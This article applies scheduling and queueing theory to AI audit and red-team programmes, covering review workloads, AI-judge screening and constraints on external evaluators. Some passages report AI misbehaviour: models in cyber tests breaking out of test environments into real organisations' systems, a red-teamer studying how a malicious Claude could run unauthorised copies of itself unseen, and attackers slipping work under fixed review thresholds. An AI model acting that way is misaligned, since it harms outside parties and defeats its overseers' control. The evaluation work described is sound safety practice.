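Spare time at the end of the day helps work finish by closing time but doesn't shorten anyone's wait to start. Sun and Li calculated how to divide spare time among three operations in a four-hour block. In one example, the operations averaged 60, 60 and 90 minutes, leaving 30 minutes spare, and had standard deviations of 5, 10 and 15 minutes. The best division added 5 minutes to the first operation, 14 to the second and 11 to the third, giving slots of 65, 74 and 101 minutes.

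The middle operation usually got the largest share, even when all three had the same distribution and overtime cost. Spare time after the first operation can absorb only that operation's overrun and is lost if unused, while spare time after the second can absorb overruns from both. The pattern changed when idle time cost much more than overtime, and an operation got more time if the next one was especially costly to delay. So an audit followed by a meeting with outside specialists should get extra time wherever it falls in the day.

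But correcting biased estimates can help far more than adding gaps. In a companion paper, *Reducing tardiness from scheduled start times by making adjustments* (2009), Wachtel and Dexter compared ways to reduce lateness, using data from their two surgical suites. Gaps between surgeons reduced lateness by more than half for the operations right after the gaps, but by only 4% to 8% overall, because few days had room for a gap. Moving operations to other rooms reduced overall lateness by 6% to 9%. Correcting the schedule for late first starts and for each specialty's average error in estimating durations reduced overall lateness by 30% to 35%.

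The correction gives surgeons and patients more accurate start times, so they spend less time waiting, though it doesn't shorten the operations themselves. A review team can correct its own estimates by multiplying each one by the average ratio of actual to estimated time for past audits of the same kind.

Late starts also do less harm when work can move. Dexter, Epstein and Penning (2019), in *Late first-case of the day starts do not cause greater minutes*, studied an endoscopy suite with largely interchangeable rooms. As the title indicates, late first starts there didn't increase the time that rooms ran past the end of the working day.

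#### Should the most variable sessions go last?

Suppose a reviewer has two sessions, X and Y, each in a three-hour slot. X always takes three hours, and Y is equally likely to take two or four. If Y goes first, X starts half an hour late on average, and the reviewer finishes after 6.5 hours on average. If X goes first, Y always starts on time, and the reviewer finishes after 6 hours on average.

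This is the argument for the *smallest-variance-first* rule, which puts the most predictable sessions at the start of the day. *Performance of the smallest-variance-first rule in appointment sequencing* (de Kemp, Mandjes and Olver, 2018) studies one doctor seeing a series of patients, and scores each order by combining patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time, so lower is better. If each slot is as long as that patient's appointment takes on average, the rule's score is at most four times the lowest possible for a broad class of distributions, including lognormals typical of healthcare, and at most twice if the distributions are also symmetric. In numerical tests with lognormal and exponential times, its score was within 1% of the best order's.

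The rule isn't always optimal. In one example from the same class of distributions, its order is 52% worse than the best one. When every slot equals the average time, the rule comes arbitrarily close to optimal as the number of patients grows, but not if the planner also chooses the best slot lengths. *Robust Appointment Scheduling with Waiting Time Guarantees* (2024) takes a worst-case approach and proves a version of the rule optimal when idle time always has the same weight and every patient turns up, but the general problem is NP-hard.

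These results give every patient's waiting equal weight, which doesn't suit audits well. For the reviewer who has B, C and D, putting B last because it is the least predictable gives the order C, D, B. If nothing overruns, this order raises the weighted completion time from 93 to 113, compared with doing B first. If B takes ten hours, it lowers the total from 171 to 149. Putting B last is therefore better on average only if B has more than about a 48% chance of taking ten hours.

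Leaving unpredictable sessions until the end can also make the day run late. Long surgeries tend to vary more than short ones. *Simulation-based evaluation of operating room management policies* found that scheduling the shortest first allowed more surgeries per week but caused the most overtime. Scheduling the longest first caused the least overtime but allowed the fewest surgeries. Two reviewers with a fixed launch date may therefore do better starting B and E early. Smallest-variance-first is more useful when one reviewer has promised start times to other people and the weights are similar.

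### When to change the plan

A team needs written rules for replanning, because decisions made under pressure can be poor. *A behavioral study of daily mean turnover times* (2013) describes earlier research in which psychological biases made day-of-surgery decisions worse than random chance at reducing the time operating rooms ran over. Replanning too often is also disruptive. At the hospital Balzer and colleagues studied, 36% of operations got a new start time between the previous day and 7 a.m.

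Recoverable robust plans limit the number of changes in advance. A simpler approach is to make a new plan at set times, perhaps every morning, and freeze some parts of it:

1. Sessions already under way stay with their reviewers, unless a reviewer becomes unavailable.
2. Sessions due to start before the next planning time keep their slots if outside people or a booked test environment depend on them.
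3. Finished reviews stay finished unless the evidence changes. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* applies this rule to an agent's reviews of its own work. For an audit, a new model version would usually count as new evidence.

Between planning times, the team should replan only if an event breaks the current plan, such as a reviewer falling ill, a model version arriving late, or a session looking likely to run past the next frozen start time. Urgent new work can also force a change. In the 20 days of surgery schedules that *Resilience in the Surgical Scheduling to Support Adaptive Scheduling System* examined, emergencies made up 18% of daily operations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, with a mandatory response when work exceeds it. A team could also replan when work exceeds that limit.

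It is better to ask about progress before a slot runs out. In the four-hour lognormal example, half of all sessions are still running at hour 4, and half of those will go past the six hours booked. A session still running at hour 6 needs about three more hours on average, and applying the 75% rule again to the remaining time extends the booking to about hour 10. A reviewer who asks for "another half-hour" at hour 6 is probably being optimistic, unless they can list exactly what remains.

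Suppose the first reviewer in the six-session example has A, E and F, and the second has B, C and D. At hour 4, the second reports that B will take ten hours. The first has finished A and will finish E at hour 8. Without a new plan, D ends at hour 18. A is finished and B and E are under way, so those three are frozen and only C, D and F can be reassigned. If the first reviewer takes over C, both reviewers finish at hour 15.

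That is still an hour past the 14 hours each reviewer has before the launch. If the team can't extend the limit, it has to leave something out, and F has the lowest weight. The first reviewer then takes D and the second keeps C, and both finish at hour 13. Only one session moves to a different reviewer, but somebody with authority over the launch has to accept that it will go ahead without F.

### When to stop an open-ended session

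To decide when to end a red-team exercise, the team should compare the value of another hour with what the reviewer could do instead. A simple estimate combines past results with the current session. If similar exercises have averaged two serious findings in four hours, the expected number per hour is

(2 + findings so far) / (4 + hours so far)

After six hours with one finding, the estimated rate is 3/10, or 0.3 findings per hour. If another exercise is likely to produce 0.5 equally serious findings per hour, the reviewer should switch unless getting started takes too long. The estimate assumes a constant rate, but reviewers usually find the easiest problems first, so the true rate for the next hour is probably lower. A team that cares about rare catastrophic failures should weight findings by severity, or an exercise that produces many trivial findings will take reviewer time away from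 the others.

A team that stops because it has found nothing may still have left a lot to find. If serious findings arrive at a constant average rate of one every two hours, there is a 5% chance of finding none in six hours. By the same standard, after h hours without a finding, rates of up to about 3/h per hour remain plausible. The team should therefore report how long it searched and which methods it used.

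An approval check can sometimes end much sooner. In Zhou and colleagues' model, the agent redoes every step after the first error, so a reviewer who finds a blocking fault at step 10 of 33 gains little by checking the remaining 23 before sending the work back. An audit meant to measure how often the agent fails has to continue past the first fault to count any later ones.

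## How workload affects waiting and review quality

The two reviewers in the example have 28 hours for 24 hours of work, and they know the whole list in advance. A reviewer who handles approval requests as they arrive could have just as much spare time and still have a long queue, because requests sometimes arrive close together and the reviewer can't use a quiet morning to start on requests that haven't arrived.

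### The waiting-time formula

Suppose one reviewer takes requests in the order they arrive, and they arrive at random times. The *Pollaczek–Khinchine formula* gives the average time that a request waits before its review starts:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

Here ρ is utilisation and c² is the *squared coefficient of variation*, the variance of review times divided by the square of their average.

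To see where the formula comes from, consider what a new request finds when it arrives. With probability ρ the reviewer is busy, and the request has to wait for the current review to end. It also has to wait for every request ahead of it, and that work takes ρ times the average wait. The average wait W therefore satisfies

W = ρ × (average time left in the current review) + ρW

Solving for W gives the factor ρ/(1 − ρ), which is 1 at 50% utilisation, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%.

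When a new request arrives during a review, the time left in that review averages more than half the average review time, because requests are more likely to arrive during long reviews than short ones. If half of all reviews take one hour and half take nine, the reviewer spends 90% of their working time on the nine-hour reviews. The average time left is then 4.1 hours, compared with 2.5 hours for half the average review. The factor (1 + c²)/2 accounts for this difference.

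The table gives the average wait in hours when the average review takes one hour. Lognormal review times with σ = 0.6 have a c² of 0.43.

| Utilisation | All reviews equally long (c² = 0) | Lognormal, σ = 0.6 (c² = 0.43) | Very uneven (c² = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 2.9 | 10.0 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 6.4 | 22.5 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 13.6 | 47.5 |

Raising a reviewer's utilisation from 80% to 95% adds 19% to the workload but makes the average wait almost five times as long. Uneven review times can lengthen waits as much. Suppose 99 in 100 approval checks take almost no time, and the other needs a ten-hour investigation. The average check takes six minutes, but at 80% utilisation the average wait is 20 hours. If the reviewer hands every investigation to a colleague, the remaining checks hardly wait.

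The formula underestimates waits if requests come in bursts, such as just before a launch. A common approximation, due to Kingman, replaces the 1 in (1 + c²)/2 with the squared coefficient of variation of the times between arrivals. If that value is 4, the 2.9-hour wait at 80% utilisation becomes 8.9 hours. Two reviewers sharing one queue would roughly halve the wait at 80% utilisation. These figures are all long-run averages, and at 95% utilisation a queue can take hundreds of working hours to approach its average. A team that is this busy for only a week may therefore never see a 13.6-hour wait.

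### When missed errors come back as work

An AI that drafts work for people to check usually reduces the average time they spend on each task, but it can make that time less predictable. *Queue & AI*, which Silvia Bartolucci and Pierpaolo Vivo released in May 2026, shows that this unpredictability can make the queue longer.

In their model, a team either does a task by hand or checks an AI's draft. The same team corrects any error the check misses. In one example, a task takes one hour by hand, with a c² of 0.10. Checking a draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that escapes the check and then takes about 2 hours 20 minutes to correct. AI-assisted tasks therefore take 0.85 hours on average, 15% less than by hand, but their c² is 1.25.

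Let τ be the average human time per task, with the subscript a for AI-assisted work and h for work done by hand. Bartolucci and Vivo use the waiting-time formula to show that AI shortens the average wait only if

(1 + cₐ²)/(1 + cₕ²) < (τₕ/τₐ)² × (1 − ρₐ)/(1 − ρₕ)

The left side is how much less predictable the work becomes with AI. The right side is how much added unpredictability the team can tolerate given the time saved, and it grows as the manual team approaches full utilisation. In the example, the left side is 2.05. If a task arrives every two hours on average, the right side is 1.59, so using AI lengthens the average wait from 33 minutes to 42. If nine tasks arrive every ten hours, the right side is 3.25, so AI shortens the wait from 5.0 hours to 3.1. The average waits are equal when doing everything by hand would take 76% of the team's time.

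This probably overstates the problem, because the model treats a check and any later correction as one continuous block of work. In practice, an error may be discovered days later, after the team has finished other reviews. If corrections arrive as separate requests at random times, the two methods give the same wait before a first review at about 52% utilisation instead of 76%. However, a task with a missed error would then wait in the queue twice.

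If the team can't keep up by hand, AI must save enough time overall to close the gap. With 11 one-hour tasks arriving every ten hours, the queue grows without limit unless the team uses AI for more than 61% of them. With 12 tasks, even using AI for all of them isn't enough. These calculations must include time spent on corrections. If customers or another department have to fix the errors, the reviewers' records will make AI look more efficient than it is.

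#### Why busy reviewers may check less

Bartolucci and Vivo also work out how long a reviewer should spend on each draft. Let π be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the draft contains an error, K the cost of missing it, and θ the cost to the rest of the queue of one more hour of checking. They assume that checking for r hours multiplies the remaining risk by exp(−κr), where κ measures the reviewer's skill. The reviewer then chooses r to minimise

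θr + πK × exp(−κr)

In the solution, the reviewer skips any draft whose risk is below θ/(κK) and checks every other draft until its remaining risk falls to that level. As the queue grows, θ rises, so the reviewer skips more drafts and spends less time on the others.

In one example, risky drafts become more common. Because they take longer to check, each reviewer-hour becomes more valuable and the threshold rises from 11% to 33%. The reviewer then spends less time on each risky draft. One with a 50% chance of error would get a 13-minute check instead of a 46-minute one.

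Bartolucci and Vivo point out that an attacker can get past a fixed threshold by aiming just below it, so they suggest making some checks random. All their numbers are illustrative, and they did not test the model in a workplace. The result describes what a reviewer who weighed these trade-offs correctly would do, and tired or hurried people may act differently.

### Screening by an AI judge

A second AI, often called an *AI judge*, can relieve reviewers by screening outputs first and sending bad ones back to be redone. Lin and Zhang (2026) model this arrangement in *When to Screen, When to Bypass*. The judge saves reviewers time by rejecting faulty outputs, but the AI agents must also redo any correct outputs it rejects. Whether screening helps overall depends on whether reviewers or agents are in shorter supply.

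Suppose a group of agents can produce 100 outputs a day, including ones they redo, and 70% are correct. A judge rejects 20% of correct outputs and 80% of faulty ones, so out of every 100 outputs it passes 62, of which 56 are correct. The table shows how many correct outputs the reviewers approve each day, assuming they never make mistakes and the judge has unlimited capacity.

| Outputs people can review per day | No judge | Judge screens everything | Best arrangement |
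|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 45 | 45 (screen everything) |
| 80 | 56 | 56 | 63 (screen about half) |
| 100 | 70 | 56 | 70 (screen nothing) |

With 50 human reviews a day, the judge raises output by 29% because reviewers waste less time on faulty work. With 100, the same judge lowers output by 20% because the agents are now the bottleneck, and each correct output the judge rejects takes up agent time that could have gone to a new task. At that capacity, the judge should be left unused even if it costs nothing to run.

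Workload can also change which tasks are best to screen. A strict judge misses few faults but rejects a lot of good work, while a lenient judge does the opposite. Lin and Zhang show that when reviewers are scarce, screening should prioritize tasks on which the judge is strict. When agents are scarce, it should prioritize tasks on which the judge is lenient.

Lin and Zhang prove that, as the system grows, their method for choosing which outputs to screen approaches the maximum number of tasks that can pass human review. In simulations, it also did better than screening everything or nothing. These results come from a model that counts every task that passes review as a success, even if both the judge and the reviewer missed an error. The model also wouldn't show the harm if reviewers became less careful because they trusted the judge.

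### What happened at software companies

Software companies provide the best field evidence on how reviewers cope with more AI-written work. The three main studies measure elapsed time, so they don't show how long anyone spent reading code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer. By April 2026, the total number of changes was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them was only 1.5 times as high, so the load per reviewer had roughly doubled.

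| Share of code changes | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, because the total number of changes tripled and the share without human review also rose about threefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. This fits the prediction that busy reviewers check less, but doesn't test it directly, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to say. The company also chose to let an AI approve some changes, so part of the decline in human review was a policy decision.

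The evidence about causes is stronger for individual developers than for the company as a whole. He et al. compared developers' work before and after they began using AI, using colleagues whose AI use did not change at that time as a comparison group. After developers adopted AI, their code changes took about 12% longer to review on average. They also became about 37% larger, which may explain much of the delay. In a separate comparison, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than the same author's other changes in the same month, after adjusting for size. This is only a correlation, because the company decided which changes to label and the labelled ones may have been more complex.

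The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, and AI-written changes didn't lead to unusually many bug fixes within two weeks. These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but He and colleagues acknowledge that such measures miss many defects. The problems that worry an AI auditor might also take longer than two weeks to appear.

#### Automated approval at Meta

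*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) reports that changes per developer rose 51% in a year, while the lines of code in each human-approved change roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta responded with RADAR, a system that approves low-risk changes automatically. For most AI-written changes, RADAR applies fixed rules, a model that predicts the risk of an incident, and an AI that reads the code. If any of these checks flags the change, a person reviews it.

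Meta's RADAR has reviewed about 535,000 changes and put about 332,000 of them into use. Developers undid RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and these changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Meta designed RADAR to select the safest changes, so these rates don't show that it reviews code better than people do. A fairer test would take changes that qualify for automatic approval and assign some of them to human reviewers at random.

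The median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower with RADAR than with human review. The paper also reports that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", which can't be literally true because a time can't fall by more than 100%. Neither figure shows how much reviewer time the system saved. If 60% of changes need five minutes of review each and the rest need 30, automating the short reviews removes 60% of the changes from the human queue but only 20% of the work. Each remaining review takes 30 minutes, compared with an average of 15 before, so a team that plans by counting reviews would assign each person too many.

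An organisation also needs evidence before it stops reviewing a class of changes. *Counting the Bandages* recommends about 3/q audits with no faults, where q is the highest error rate the organisation would accept. If q is 1%, that means about 300 audits of the same kind of work.

#### Evidence from many companies

Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard, studied 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, using data from the software-analytics company Jellyfish. TechRadar reports that with AI, the number of code changes rose by 23%, comments per change by 35%, and the share of employees who review code by 14%. The average time to review and complete a change rose from 7.0 days to 10.5. Chen and Stratton found no significant increase in completed software.

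If the number of employees stayed the same, these figures mean that each reviewer handled about 8% more changes and wrote about 46% more comments. At the company He and colleagues studied, by contrast, the load per reviewer doubled and the share of changes with comments fell. Reviewers may comment more on AI-written code until the volume becomes too great, but comparing two studies with different methods can't establish this.

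It is also uncertain whether AI slows code changes down overall. Jellyfish, describing an earlier version of the paper, says they move through the process faster. Both descriptions could be correct if AI shortens coding time by more than it lengthens review. Companies also chose when to adopt AI, so other things they changed at the same time could affect the results.

Demirer and colleagues likewise attribute the small rise in software releases to human bottlenecks. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so if human effort became 10% more expensive relative to AI, the ratio of AI to human effort would rise by only about 2.5%. On this estimate, more AI output can't make up for a shortage of people to handle it.

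Developers give mixed accounts of how AI affects code review. Survey respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported more pressure from the volume of reviews, and 26% called low-effort AI-generated submissions from newcomers a major problem. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), interviewees said that AI-written changes contained more recurring mistakes, but a much larger group of survey respondents reported the opposite. A team should therefore measure its own error rates instead of assuming that AI-written work needs more or less review.

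### Haste, fatigue and missed errors

Field data can show that reviewers became busier and commented less, but an experiment is needed to show whether they missed more errors. *Counting the Bandages* tested the effect of false confidence on AI reviewers. Some were told that the drafter's error rate was 3% when it was 30%. They checked nothing against the source in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. Reviewers told the true rate checked something in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client.

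False confidence saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused an average of 135 minutes of extra work, assuming that each wrong figure that reached the client added 600 minutes. Wrong figures got through only when reviewers didn't look up a line that exposed them. Across all three versions of the experiment, reviewers corrected the figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up such a line.

People can look straight at an error and miss it, as they did with small errors in the agent logs of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They may also make less effort when faults are rare, since a reviewer who has approved 50 harmless requests in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use the term *approval fatigue* for what happens when people who must keep approving an agent's actions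 stop paying close attention to them. They also argue that relying on AI erodes the skills people need to oversee it. They base their argument on earlier research and users' accounts, so they don't say how many approvals a person can handle before their attention declines.

Time limits don't always cause more errors. In Bertuccelli and Cummings' drone experiment, the time limit had no significant effect on the share of targets found, though participants could return to an image later. The reviewer of AI-generated advertisements who sped up also marked fewer faults by the end, but only one person was tested and went through the items once, so haste, tiredness and boredom could each explain the decline. A team would have to randomize the time limit and the order of the items to separate these causes.

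### Adding error rates to a schedule

A plan that treats review times as fixed can't show what a team loses by rushing. The simplest remedy is to estimate the chance that a fault remains after r hours of review. Bartolucci and Vivo use the curve

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × exp(−κr)

where p₀ is the chance of a fault before review and p∞ is the chance of one that no amount of review would reveal.

Suppose p₀ is 30%, p∞ is 2% and κ is 2 per hour, so that each half-hour of review finds 63% of the remaining detectable faults. One reviewer receives an average of six requests every ten hours. Each missed fault comes back later and takes the same reviewer eight hours to correct. The table applies the waiting-time formula to reviews of different lengths, treating corrections as separate requests that arrive at random.

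| Minutes per review | Chance that a fault remains | Utilisation, reviews only | Utilisation, with corrections | Average wait (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 19% | 15% | 106% | Grows without limit |
| 30 | 12% | 30% | 89% | 22 |
| 45 | 8% | 45% | 85% | 11 |
| 60 | 6% | 60% | 88% | 12 |
| 90 | 3% | 90% | 106% | Grows without limit |

Cutting reviews from an hour to half an hour saves the reviewer no time overall, because corrections use up the time saved. It also nearly doubles the average wait. Reviews of 45 minutes and an hour lead to about the same wait, but hour-long reviews let fewer faults through, so an hour is the better choice.

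If other people suffer the consequences of a missed fault, the fault may never come back to the reviewer as work, and the shortest review will appear most efficient. The team should then set a maximum for p(r) and find the shortest review that meets it. With the same curve, keeping the remaining risk below 5% takes about 67 minutes of review.

When the list of sessions is known, a planner can give the scheduling software two or three versions of each session, each with its own length and chance of missing a fault. The software chooses exactly one version of each session to minimise weighted completion time plus the expected penalty for missed faults, or to keep the expected number of missed faults below a limit.

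Suppose a reviewer in the six-session example does B, C and D in that order, and could shorten C by one hour. C and D would then both finish an hour earlier, which lowers the weighted completion time by 3 + 4 = 7. If the shorter review raises the chance of missing a serious fault by four percentage points, it is worthwhile only if the harm from missing that fault is less than 7/0.04 = 175 in the same units. If the software ignored this harm, it would always choose the shorter review.

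The team can estimate the curve by planting known faults and assigning time limits at random. Past logs aren't enough, because reviewers tend to spend longer on outputs that look suspicious, which can make longer reviews seem to leave more faults behind. The team needs about 80 planted faults at each time limit to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between finding 60% of faults and finding 80%. *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so the team should treat the curve as optimistic.

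The same method can account for fatigue. If tests with planted faults show that κ falls from 2 in the morning to 1.5 late in the day, a review that takes an hour in the morning needs 80 minutes in the late afternoon to leave the same risk. The scheduler should book the extra 20 minutes or move the review to the next morning.

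## Practical constraints on audit and red-team programmes

The two reviewers in the example can start any of the six sessions whenever they like, but outside evaluators have to wait until the developer gives them access to the model. Their findings can affect the release only if the developer receives them beforehand.

### How long evaluators get

Outside evaluators can have very little time with a model before its release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. For Sonnet 4.5, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, had less than a week. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary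 way for companies to comply with the AI Act, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed, so they often find only obvious weaknesses. If the two reviewers in the example had the model for one week, each would have seven hours. If nothing overran, one could do sessions A and D and the other B and C, leaving out E and F. But B might take ten hours, so they could promise only A, C and D, which would fit even if all three ran to their longest. With 20 business days, each reviewer would have 28 hours, and the best plan would finish all six sessions by hour 21 even if every one overran.

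Some outside reviews take several weeks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes one of gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI had retrained them to estimate how dangerous they could become. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so the assessors checked its methods and results instead. For a 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, one red-teamer spent three weeks inside Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, he had to work out how a malicious Claude could run unauthorised copies of itself without being caught.

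Red-team exercises vary even more. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 38 examples of red-teaming by people and 190 automated methods. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, and the participants from crowdworkers to licensed professionals. Some exercises brought everybody together in person, while others were small tasks that people did in their own time. An average across exercises this different would be useless for planning any one of them.

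The instructions also affect what an exercise finds. Feffer and colleagues had an AI model make 22,500 attacks on five other models, using 45 sets of instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they defined harm explicitly. Human red-teamers may respond differently, but a team that uses past findings per hour to decide when to stop should still check that the earlier exercises had similar instructions.

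### When the model changes during testing

More time for testing also gives the developer more time to change the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that the model may change so much over 20 business days that the tested version is too different from the released one. Developers can reduce this problem by giving testers several versions. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI stated that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final launch candidates.

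A planner can treat these as two sets of sessions with different release times. Evaluators can use the early version to build their tests and look for weaknesses, then repeat the most important tests on the final one. Suppose the model has an even chance of changing enough to require repeat tests, which would take 30% of the original 24 hours. The expected total is 27.6 hours, just within the team's 28. But if the model changes that much, the total is 31.2 hours, more than the team has. The team should therefore decide in advance which tests it would repeat and which sessions it would drop.

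Fixes also create a need for repeat tests. An evaluation expert in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a cycle of testing, fixing and further testing before a company decides on release. But under the EU Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, companies don't have to redo parts of earlier risk assessments that are still appropriate.

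### Who can do the work, and when

Security checks can delay a reviewer's start. From early December 2026, staff from the nonprofit research lab Transluce are due to spend six weeks at OpenAI examining its tests for deception and similar behaviour. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each of them beforehand and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A reviewer who needs such approval has a release time, just as a session does. The team should get at least one spare person approved, because only someone already approved can replace a sick reviewer at short notice.

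Approved reviewers may still have to wait for information. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators at OpenAI, the evaluators must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Evaluators should send requests early and have other work to do while they wait.

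Specialists are scarce, so their time should go only to the parts of a session that need them. For its assessments of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked biology experts to try their own scenarios and judge how much the model would help a novice. Suppose session D takes five hours and needs a biologist, who is available for seven hours a week. The biologist can do only one such session a week alone, but three if somebody else spends three hours preparing the material for each and the biologist spends two judging it.

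Time differences lengthen any session that several people must attend. Charnock and colleagues point out that secure enclaves, which let evaluators test a model without exposing its confidential details, still require all parties to be online at the same time. Nine-to-five office hours in London and San Francisco normally don't overlap. If the Londoners stay an hour late and the Californians start an hour early, they share two hours a day. A four-hour session then takes two days, and session B could take a working week.

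#### Independence

Independence rules reduce the number of eligible reviewers. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. In the assignment programme, a cool-off period forbids pairing a reviewer with a session until a set date.

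Large firms can supply more staff, but they are more likely to have other business with the developer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, which works inside the company. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, which removes one source of dependence but means Transluce has to pay its staff from other funds.

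Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who assess several companies could inadvertently carry one company's technical knowledge to another. Giving each company its own evaluators would reduce this risk but lose the flexibility of a common pool.

#### Distressing material

Some red-teamers have to read or provoke descriptions of violence and abuse. A team can protect them by limiting their hours on such material and letting them decline it. If the limit is two hours a day and session E consists entirely of such material, its six hours take three days, or six days if it overruns by the full amount. The reviewer can do other work in between, so the limit mainly affects elapsed time. The planner also needs more than one person willing to do each of these sessions, so that someone else can take over if a reviewer declines.

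### Second readings and writing up

A timetable that includes only the first reading of each output can badly underestimate the work. The table adds other common tasks to the six-session example. The extra hours are assumptions, which a team should replace with its own figures.

| Task | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|
| First reading, all six sessions | 24 |
| Writing up, one hour per session | 6 |
| Second reading of a quarter of the material | 6 |
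| Both reviewers discuss disagreements for half an hour | 1 |
| Repeating half of A and B on the final model | 3 |
| Total | 40 |

The total is 43% more than the two reviewers' 28 hours, even if nothing overruns. At their usual pace, they would need almost three weeks.

The time needed for second readings depends on how often reviewers disagree. Suppose a team has 40 agent logs that each take half an hour to read, so reading them all once takes 20 hours. If a second person reads every log, they disagree about a quarter of them, and both spend 15 minutes settling each disagreement, the total is 45 hours. If the second person reads only ten logs chosen at random, the total is about 26 hours. The team can still see how often reviewers disagree, but most individual mistakes go uncorrected. A sensible compromise is to have a second person read every log that could block a launch and a random sample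 of the rest.

The second reader should not have seen the first reader's conclusions, which limits who can do the second reading. In a team of two, each reviewer has to check the other's work. The second reading also can't start until the second reader is free, so the planner should enter it as a separate session instead of adding its hours to the first.

Publication takes more time. Transluce has to send OpenAI its report before publishing it, and OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A team that needs to influence a launch should therefore report its findings to the decision-makers first and schedule the public version separately.

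### When a whole class of sessions stops

A fault in shared test equipment can stop many sessions at once. OpenAI describes an external cyber evaluation in which models had to find hidden information in a simulated network. A configuration error gave them access to the public internet, and the fictional target's name happened to match a real web address. One model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic disclosed similar failures, in which Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations in 2026, which it announced in August, and later resumed them.

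Suppose B and E are cyber sessions and their test environment is closed for the first of the team's two weeks. The other four sessions take 14 nominal hours, exactly what the two reviewers have that week. One reviewer can do A and D, and the other C and F. In the second week, one does B and the other E. If no session overruns, everything finishes by hour 13. With a full overrun, B would end at hour 17 and E at hour 19, both past the 14-hour limit. The closure therefore leaves too little time for overruns in the plan's two least predictable sessions.

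If the halt lasts both weeks, B and E, which account for 9 of the 21 units of weight, can't happen before the launch. Extra reviewers wouldn't help. Neither would a larger budget of uncertainty, because it only covers sessions that run long, and these sessions couldn't start. The team needs a separate scenario for each piece of shared equipment, and somebody must decide in advance whether to delay the launch if a halt occurs.

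When the environment reopens, the team has to check it before the first session, and testers from every project that waited will want it immediately. If four projects each postponed ten hours of testing and the environment supports 20 hours a week, clearing the backlog takes two weeks even if no new work arrives.

### Growing demand for the same evaluators

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues for testing much earlier than the weeks before a release, pointing out that some of the worst risks can arise while a developer uses a model internally, often long before the public can. Testing throughout development would spread the work more evenly over the year, but would probably require many more hours in total.

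In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give embedded evaluators access like that of their own employees. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun to do so for a team from METR. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire, but on narrower terms. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

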